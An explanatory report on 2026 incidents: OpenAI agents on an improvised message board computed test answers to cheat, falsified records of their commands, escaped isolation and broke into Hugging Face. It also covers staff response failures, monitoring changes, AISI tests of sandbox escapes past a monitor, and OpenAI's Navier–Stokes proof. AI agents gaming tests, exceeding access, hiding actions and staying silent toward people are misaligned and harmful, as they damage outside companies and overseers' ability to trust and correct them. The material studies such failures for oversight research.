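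Another agent announced a riskier step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It waited about 40 seconds, saw no veto and proceeded. Agents had copied the form of a human committee's rule, but silence means consent only if those who might object have had time to read the proposal. At that speed, the rule offered little protection. If the one agent with a good reason to object checked the board every ten minutes, the chance that it would check during those 40 seconds would be 40/600, or about 7%.

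### The answer that agents confirmed

Within an hour of the first message, an agent called c03220 suggested that agents could calculate the flag for any task from public information, without attacking the program. Another agent, V8SAME, had captured the real flag from its own target program. It found that this flag matched the calculated one and told the board.

A single comparison with ground truth had validated this claim. That was strong evidence, because a wrong formula would almost never produce the right text by luck. It did not prove that the method worked for every task, since OpenAI could have generated other flags differently, and one agent later put its confidence at over 90%. The method was general. Greenblatt (2026) says that agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours.

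### The grader that did not exist

Most agents on the board still treated the answer as useless because of a second claim that they had not tested. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader, probably another AI model, would read each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had not used the assigned flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags.

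Tracing the claim about bixonimania to its origin would have exposed the hoax, but this belief came from a genuine research paper. EHO Musings' *Alignment and Reward Hacking (OpenAI/HuggingFace)* (2026), a newsletter, quotes OpenAI's explanation that its internal grader differed from the published set-up, so the paper may have been correct about a different system. The agreement of hundreds of agents was worth little more than one reading of the paper, because nearly all of them ran on the same model and relied on that paper.

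The agents could not test the belief by submitting a calculated flag, because an agent stopped running once it had submitted and no other agent learned its score. Seeing one such score would have told all of them whether the belief was right, since OpenAI used the same kind of grader for every agent.

Some agents tried to get round this by leaving behind small scripts that would report to the board when the grader ran. The first successful ones showed only that some process had read the flag. A later one, to which a dozen or more agents contributed suggestions or files, revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. These experiments did not test the most important assumption. Wijk and colleagues describe no script that reported a pass or a fail, though they did not find out how the last attempt ended.

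The false claim that the grader checked transcripts kept agents from using flags they could calculate. An agent that had seen its calculated flag called itself "poisoned", because it expected the grader to notice where the flag first appeared in its transcript. Agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face began, most of the board's activity went into deceiving a check that did not exist. Agents also learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contain such changes, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

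OpenAI's verdict, as EHO Musings quotes it, was that "The agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

### Forecasts that failed in public

Agents corrected one another much faster when they could all observe whether a claim's prediction came true. Their sandboxes sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state, and many agents hoped to use these resets to their advantage. Early on, several suspected that a lack of memory caused the resets. Others then reported resets with plenty of memory free, and the idea lost support.

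On the evening of 9 July, after a wave of resets, an agent called OUR057A announced that such waves came at regular intervals. It gave a time for the next one and told one team to get ready. The wave did not come, and other agents quickly rejected the claim. They could check it easily because each could see whether its own sandbox had restarted.

But refuting one forecast did not make agents more careful about the next. After two larger waves around midnight on 10 July, another agent used the time between them to predict a third. A single interval can't show that waves will keep coming at that spacing. The agent still persuaded others to hurry their experiments, and again nothing happened at the predicted time.

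Agents also ran a deliberate test, in which one volunteered to force a reset by a method that might shut it down for good. It announced what it was about to do and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others had concluded that the damage was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the attempt. They were right, since the volunteer's transcript ends just after the experiment. Later, an agent set up a script that posted to the board at regular intervals, so that the posts would stop when a reset happened. This gave the group exact times to reason from.

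### False alarms and borrowed names

The scripts meant to report on the grader also sent alarms when agents accidentally touched their own flags. Several agents apologised to the board and explained that their alarms were false. A reader could not tell a false alarm from a real one by the message alone, so corrections depended on the sender noticing and admitting its mistake.

Names were unreliable too, because any agent could post under any name. At about 07:00 on 13 July, an agent reported that it had confused two names, posted as someone else and triggered an action by mistake. Within about half an hour, agents began signing messages cryptographically. To sign, an agent published a public key and attached to each message a code that only the holder of the matching private key could produce, so others could confirm that the message came from whoever had published the key. At least 19 agents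 published keys in just over two hours, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day.

Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one seems not to have. It asked itself whether it should verify a message, noted which agent appeared to have signed it, acted on it and then cited the signed authorisation. An unchecked signature can be worse than none, because it makes a forged message look trustworthy. Even a valid signature shows only who wrote a claim, so signing the founder's false statement about the grader would not have made it true.

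The four cases differ mainly in how hard it was for agents to check what they believed. They could compare a flag or watch for a reset while they kept working. A wrong name was harder to spot, and they dealt with it only after it had caused trouble. The false belief about whether the grader read transcripts did the most damage and was the hardest to test, because an agent had to end its own run to find out and the answer would not have reached the others.

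### From one in five to nine in ten

The attack on Hugging Face began with the search for information about the grader. Agents hoped to find records of other test runs there, and some thought the company might host part of the grading system. At first only about 20% of the agents on the board took part. Early on 11 July one agent reported that it had obtained internal data from the company. After a second agent reproduced the result and posted it, hundreds of others stopped their other work, and more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data.

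This resembles the cascades in the majority experiments, except that those agents had only one another's choices to go by, and these also had a confirmed result. One agent dropped a project on the grader because, according to its reasoning, the news from Hugging Face was more important. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files were about the attack.

The second agent had confirmed that the break-in worked, but nobody had confirmed that it would help with the test. The successor assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they were supposed to attack. They found none, and the successor seems to have dropped the matter. The investigators could not establish why some agents had expected a connection. Reproducing a result is normally good scientific practice, but here it led several hundred more agents to join a badly founded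 plan.

### Why agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
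| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents attacked a company mainly to understand the grader or get its code, so that they could learn how to get past a check that OpenAI had never built. Only a quarter of the agents were following an assignment, which is further evidence that no single leader directed them.

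Helping others appears in only 21 of the 100 cases, yet agents gave up a good deal for the group. They routinely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no free riding. Several projects needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's chances. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressured those that hesitated.

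One volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another had promised to take part but then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent told the reluctant volunteer that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the information would save hundreds. The volunteer seems to have given in. An agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed to end its run early, after reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

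A poisoned agent was one that had seen the right answer, and it could have passed by submitting it. The argument would have been reasonable if the agents had been right about the grader, but their false belief led them to ask agents that already had the right answer to give up.

Not every agent put the group first. The one that had invented the reporting scripts considered leaving behind a more ambitious script, but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had estimated that leaving the script would bring little benefit and pose a risk of more than 10% to its own task. Training had taught the agents to cooperate in approved settings, which may explain why so many others went along. They may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

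### Rare refusals

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this seldom changed what they did. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This agent had already correctly judged that the attack was out of bounds, but it used the majority's behaviour to justify continuing.

There were a few exceptions. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email a researcher from somebody else's account to request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent dropped it. The agent that vetoed the plan probably took part in the attack itself.

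Agents occasionally restrained one another. But they took their doubts to the board, where most of the others were already committed, and none alerted a person. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), researchers reproduced parts of the incident with agents that included GLM 5.2, a model from a different company. These agents also rarely raised ethical objections while they worked. When the researchers later asked them to reflect on what they had done, the agents recognised that they had cheated and that it was wrong.

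## The OpenAI message board: why people did not stop it

OpenAI staff noticed agents using a shared message board at least twice before the attack on Hugging Face, the first time more than six weeks earlier. They did not recognise the attack until a week after it ended. Almost all the evidence of what staff knew comes from OpenAI's own technical report, because the outside investigators had agreed to study the agents' behaviour and not the company's response.

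### What staff knew and decided

| Date (2026) | What people knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed. | Nothing |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced suspicious network activity to agents that were using the package store as a message board. | To let the test continue |
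| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over the store. The leaders of incident response did not know about the message board. | To replace the store and close the known flaws |
| 7 July | Nothing new | To restart the security tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. | To ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
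| 19 July | An alert led staff to agents that were taking a security test. | To stop the test |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. | To contact Hugging Face and block the test entirely |

The 27 June alert came from a tool that had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. Responders correctly worked out that agents taking the ExploitGym test were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The activity may have seemed normal because agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses.

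Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, and by 29 June they were running their own commands on it. Their heavy use crashed it late on 4 July. The responders who investigated took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software.

The repairs addressed how agents had become administrators, but agents could still create folders, and they used folder names as their next message board. The new store went online early on 6 July, and less than two days later an agent had reached the internet through it.

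As far as anyone has established, OpenAI did not intervene during the rest of the attack. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in an account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store. Neither company could have made the connection so easily without the other's records.

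### Failures of interpretation, communication and speed

When staff made the decision of 27 June, they had already found the most important fact, that supposedly isolated agents were communicating. They misinterpreted it and did not treat it as a reason to stop. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A port sweep is a familiar security problem, but agents asking one another for help was a new kind of event, and it wasn't obvious who should handle it.

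One team had seen the message board in May, and on-call staff identified it again in June. But when the restart happened on 7 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. They could therefore see the outage as the result of a software flaw that their colleagues had fixed.

Speed mattered most once the attack had begun. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent first got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential information. Credentials from that server were on the message board 26 minutes later. Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07, and in less than 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several clusters of machines. Somebody who checked on the test once a day could have missed all of this.

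The two weeks between the June alert and the first disclosure were ample time to stop the test, find out why agents were communicating, and separate them properly before restarting. Staff could have limited the attack by responding faster, and might have prevented it by making a better decision in June.

OpenAI was also slow to stop its agents after the alert that finally led to their discovery. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began shutting down the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems and took full control of one of its machines.

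These agents ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the earlier attack. They had found a signing key and code for forging access passes that earlier agents had left in the package store. Six days after the attack on Hugging Face, the second group could start from what the first had learned.

A complete shutdown took longer still. It is hard to shut everything down when nobody has a full list of what is running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

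The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. Fewer people may have been available to interpret them, although OpenAI does not give this as a reason.

### No agent told a person

The agents themselves could have alerted people. Wijk and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for any that considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating, and found only three to six. None of those agents did so. One noted that it had no user to notify. Another considered reporting exposed credentials but decided that this was not its task.

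If each of the about 700 agents in the attack had even a 1% chance of alerting somebody, independently of the others, the chance of them all staying silent would have been 0.99 to the power 700, or about one in 1,100. But most of the agents were copies of one model, so they were likely to stay silent together.

The agents had no obvious way to report, and the investigators did not see any of them look for one. It is therefore unclear whether they would have used an easy reporting tool, but their silence shows that nobody should count on these models to find a way to report on their own.

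### Why the investigation needed AI

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They could not have read all the evidence themselves. At one minute per message, the board alone would have taken:

70,000 messages × 1 minute ≈ 1,167 hours ≈ 29 forty-hour weeks

A person can read a typical message in under a minute but often can't understand it in that time, because the agents wrote in abbreviations and assumed much shared context. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

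Reading the messages as they arrived would have been more feasible. They came at an average of almost ten a minute, so about ten people would have had to read around the clock. But a handful of messages was enough to show that something was wrong, because agents meant to be isolated were in contact. Staff had already found this in May and June. The volume did make it hard to understand what the agents were planning.

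Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a private project without making clear that the code was malicious.

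Another problem was that the analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it lied to protect other agents, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. A second model from another company might have caught some errors, though different models also make many of the same mistakes.

The findings changed considerably as the investigators got more time and data. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, which began with about 80 transcripts. By the second visit the investigators had about 285, but these covered only some 30% of the relevant activity. They did not discover that agents had falsified records of their commands until the third visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts. To test whether this last set was complete, they had an AI analyst trace 100 randomly chosen messages, and it found the likely author of 99.

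The account of what the agents did is fairly complete, but the explanations of why are less certain. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that they made some judgement calls about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

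### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has expanded its use of AI monitors, which check agents' actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts) for warning signs. It previously focused this monitoring on agents that write code for its staff. The monitors now also cover the training and testing of its leading models, and OpenAI aims to cover every case in which a model can use tools.

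Several changes address the failures of June and July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and the most serious alerts page them at any time of day. Staff who are paged may end the experiment, and they are supposed to pause it if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and on tools to stop every run of a test at once.

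The rule about pausing may matter more than the faster notice, because it requires staff to have a good reason to let a test continue. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The alarm that day was correct that agents were scanning the network, but staff already knew this and thought it acceptable. OpenAI therefore also plans to list the kinds of behaviour that staff must report to others, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and to specify who may order a pause.

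If people had taken an hour to decide how to respond to a warning, they would still have had time to stop much of the attack on Hugging Face. They would have been too late to keep the first credentials off the message board, but they would have had more than ten hours before agents ran their first command on the company's servers.

OpenAI is also making it harder for agents to escape. It now runs risky code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it is isolating or replacing services that many agents share. These measures should work even if a monitor misses something. But the agents escaped in July by finding flaws nobody knew about, and better-isolated systems may have such flaws too.

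### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because agents wrote openly about cheating and rarely thought about hiding from people, so their reasoning would have given a monitor plenty of evidence.

The claim is still a judgement made in hindsight, about a monitor that OpenAI expanded after studying this incident. It also leaves open how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. In a test with 20,000 agents, a monitor that wrongly flagged one agent in a thousand would send 20 false alarms, and staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss them. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, so a day or two's warning would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they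 did to that alert.

The records that monitors read may not always be reliable either. OpenAI says that none of the agents' attempts to falsify their actions affected the logs its monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified command results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a separate log. The techniques the investigators saw also left traces, because an agent first had to take visible steps to set them up.

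More generally, future models may reveal less about what they are doing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence (*Technical primer*, 2026). An AISI report from May 2026, announced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could get worse. By December AISI had test results, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

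*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology), summarises three of the tests. In the first, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve those that would take the student up to about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down can also plan more without a monitor seeing the plan.

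In the second test, researchers told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models would leave things out without being told to.

The third test told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

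The refusals fit Mills's (2026) point in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer but also harder to monitor. Fewer models may misbehave, but people would be less likely to notice the ones that do.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's claim about July, because its monitors read reasoning as well as actions and the July agents wrote their reasoning down. But they suggest that the claim will become less true of later models. OpenAI's paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chain of thought, although it relies on two indirect measures.

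Groups of agents may remain somewhat easier to monitor than single agents, because they have to exchange information through some channel. Even agents that planned silently would have had to post their requests on the board. But the agents could disguise what they sent. Most entries on the OpenAI board were fragments of encoded files, and the investigators could decode only 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified.

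In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful as an addition to ordinary security measures, not a replacement for them, but sees no sign that the trend towards harder-to-monitor systems will reverse by itself. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies locked down their systems quickly after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. OpenAI is working on both containment and detection, but its containment measures depend less on what future models write.

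### How unusual the case was

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents coincided. It points out that its products have protections that the test lacked. When it repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. Such a large difference is good evidence that the behaviour in July isn't what ordinary users can expect.

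It is weaker evidence that a similar incident is unlikely inside an AI company, where staff regularly test models without those protections. None of the three ingredients was rare at OpenAI: many tasks were unsolved, models were trained to persist, and agents had been leaving notes since May. Researchers at the company told Wijk and colleagues that the models generally tended to improvise message boards.

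Something similar, though much smaller, happened to AISI when it accidentally set up a hacking test that nobody could solve. AISI says the model taking the test was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage. No message board was involved, so an impossible task can be enough to make a persistent model look for a way out of the test.

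Other companies have also had incidents. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and that Google's Gemini broke out of another organisation's test environment and hacked several companies. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been unusual mainly for the number of agents that worked together.

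O'Keefe and Winter call such systems "rogue AI" and describe the summer of 2026 as the time when AI "turned guilty". This is partly accurate, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face and many of them recognised that doing so was outside their task. But "rogue" suggests that the agents were the only cause, when people's decisions also contributed. OpenAI staff chose a test that included unsolvable tasks, switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and connected supposedly isolated agents to the same package store. They let the test continue in June and restarted it in July.

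Some of these decisions were reasonable at the time. A company can't measure a model's full hacking ability with its safeguards on, and nobody had seen agents use a package store as a meeting place on this scale. Even so, identifying who made each decision is more useful than blaming the agents, because most of OpenAI's remedies involve making those decisions differently.

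## The Navier–Stokes proof: 10,000 agents and a mechanical check

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluid motion, can break down. About 10,000 agents worked on it together, roughly eight times as many as had gathered on the improvised message board in July. This time OpenAI had arranged for the agents to communicate, and a computer program could check every step of their result.

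### What the agents proved

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* = ν∆*u* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point and *p* is its pressure. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The term ν∆*u* represents viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed, and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller.

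For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements, each of which would settle the question. Under statements A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats itself (B). Under statements C and D, some smooth starting flow and smooth force lead to a breakdown in the same two settings.

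OpenAI's agents proved C and D for every positive viscosity, according to CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a copy of the notes that accompany the proof files. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The force and the fluid's energy stay finite, but the fluid's speed becomes infinite.

The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, show how its size and speed are related. By the time the core is 100 times narrower, it is also nearly 100 times shorter, so its volume is about a millionth of what it was, and its speed is slightly more than 100 times higher. Kinetic energy depends on volume times speed squared, so the core's energy has fallen to about a hundredth:

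(1/1,000,000) × 100² = 1/100

The speed can therefore keep growing without infinite energy. Real water will not do this because it is made of molecules, while the equations treat it as continuous.

Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* explains that most experts omit the outside force when they state the problem, because they assumed it made no difference. The agents answered the question that the Clay Institute had published, but not whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Lei and Ren note that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since announced a breakdown without one.

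### How the agents worked

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and decided to try a new internal model on all six that were still open. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

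The researchers divided the agents into groups. Agents could send messages within their own group, read a stored copy of the web and run code. Some groups received statements A and B, which would have meant proving that flows stay smooth, and others received C and D.

The agents first succeeded on an easier problem. Nearly 100 of them took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared this role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups" (Metz, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes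 Millennium Problem in 88 hours*).

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and checking it.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes, an average of about 500 a minute, which is about 50 times the pace of the July message board. They also produced about 130 billion tokens of text, roughly 48,000 per message, so far more of their effort went into their own work than into talking. At one minute per message, reading them all would take a person more than 20 years of full-time work. The researchers steered the search largely through summaries. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents as strictly as in its other tests, but its account does not describe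 what the monitors found.

### Why separate groups can help

In the majority experiments, agents that could all see one another's choices often ended up agreeing. In a search for a proof, such agreement could lead every agent into the same dead end. Suppose ten groups each have a 20% chance of picking an approach that works. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one picks a working approach is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If nine groups copy the first, the chance is only 20%.

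Groups of copies of one model are less independent than this. Giving them different statements to prove and telling them to explore different approaches presumably offset some of that. Complete separation would have had a drawback too, because one group may have a piece of the proof that another lacks. Sharing selected ideas between groups after a while is a compromise, although a summary can spread a mistake as easily as an insight.

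Separation did harm in the Groningen simulation, where like-minded reasoners kept to themselves and became confident of something false, and nothing showed them they were wrong. In mathematics, one valid proof is enough, so a mistaken group wastes computing time but can't outvote a correct one. OpenAI did not report running the same search with a single large group, so nobody knows how much the separation contributed.

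### What Lean checks

A proof in Lean consists of a precise statement and a series of steps that lead to it. A small core program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, basic assumptions and earlier results.

For example, Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers are 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*) by a standard rule of arithmetic, and this is again twice a whole number. If an agent wrote 2*mn* instead of 2(*m* + *n*), no rule would justify the step, and Lean would reject the proof even if 10,000 agents had agreed on 2*mn*.

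This matters most for long proofs, because one bad step can ruin the whole argument. If each step in a 10,000-step proof had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of having no errors would be about one in 22,000 (0.999^10,000). With Lean, an agent can find the step that fails, repair it and recheck the proof until all of it passes. The agents on the July message board had no such test for their belief about the grader, and they acted on that belief for days.

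According to OpenAI's timetable, the work in Lean came after the search, so Lean checked the final result and not the 2.7 million messages that led to it. Agents may have passed around many false claims in those 88 hours, which would have wasted effort. A valid proof also doesn't show that the agents behaved acceptably while they looked for it.

Lean also affects what mathematicians are willing to publish. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge released three related results a few hours before OpenAI's announcement but held back a fourth because its Lean check had not finished.

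### Whether the formal statement matches the question

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. In an online discussion among Lean users, Morrison (2025) pointed out a flaw in an earlier attempt to write the Clay problem on Navier–Stokes in Lean. The statement was that a given "problem" has either a smooth solution or a breakdown, but the "problem" already included the starting conditions, so a proof would have shown little more than that a particular flow either stays smooth or doesn't. The following January, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed somebody's claim to have solved the Clay problem using the same files, and Skrivan judged the formal statement to be wrong.

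Checking a statement is much less work than checking a proof. OpenAI's original manuscript is 166 pages long, while the formal statement and its definitions are short enough for an expert to read closely. OpenAI's files include instructions for Comparator, a tool that tests whether a proof establishes a statement kept in a separate file. Mathematicians can compare that statement with someone else's, such as Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which covers all four versions. Its notes explain choices a translator has to make, such as how to define the rate of change at the first moment, when there is no earlier moment to compare it with.

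Mathematicians have since worked through the proof, which is the best evidence that it answers the intended question. Lei and Ren first explained the construction in two papers, including *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), then in November published a simpler proof that removes several stages of the original. Others were building on the result within weeks. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026), Cao, Chi and Nie proved that for a fluid starting at rest, forces that cause a breakdown lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force, at least by some measures of closeness.

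A proof can pass Lean's check and still be hard to understand. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Buckmaster describes the first AI-written proof from his project as "the most horrendous I have ever read", although Lean later verified it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Metz that solving problems with AI is like having machines lift weights for you at the gym. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of verifying results, giving credit and passing on understanding. Lei and Ren's work suggests that people can come to understand such a proof afterwards. The agents' search took 88 hours, and the simplified proof appeared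 80 days after the announcement.

### The human strategy behind the proof

Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years looking for breakdowns that involve an outside force, while most specialists were trying other methods. They build a flow from infinitely many layers, each harmless by itself, arranged so that together they produce a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces can be rough.

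By 2023 they had proved a breakdown for the Euler equations with such a rough force. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) gives the details. Their force had a first derivative but not necessarily a second, whereas the Clay problem requires derivatives of every order. With a third mathematician, Zheng, they extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity. The remaining steps were to make the force smooth and restore the full viscosity.

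Quanta Magazine reports that both AI projects relied heavily on this work. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the Clay problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither of them. OpenAI's agents did add a good deal. Lei and Ren describe the proof as combining a collapsing vortex with rapid oscillations, whose average effect cancels the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite. This construction looks quite different from a stack of layers, but it follows the same strategy of using a force to cause the breakdown and then making the force smooth.

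### The dispute over private drafts

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the same strategy for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force, and by 22 August they had verified the proof in Lean. They were still trying to turn it into a readable paper when they heard that OpenAI had learned of their progress.

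Buckmaster raised concerns that OpenAI had taken up a line of research after hearing about the pair's work, and that the drafts they had been putting into Codex might have helped OpenAI's model. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He stressed that he was not making an accusation. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted to leave Alpöge off a possible paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that the participants' accounts of these private conversations differ.

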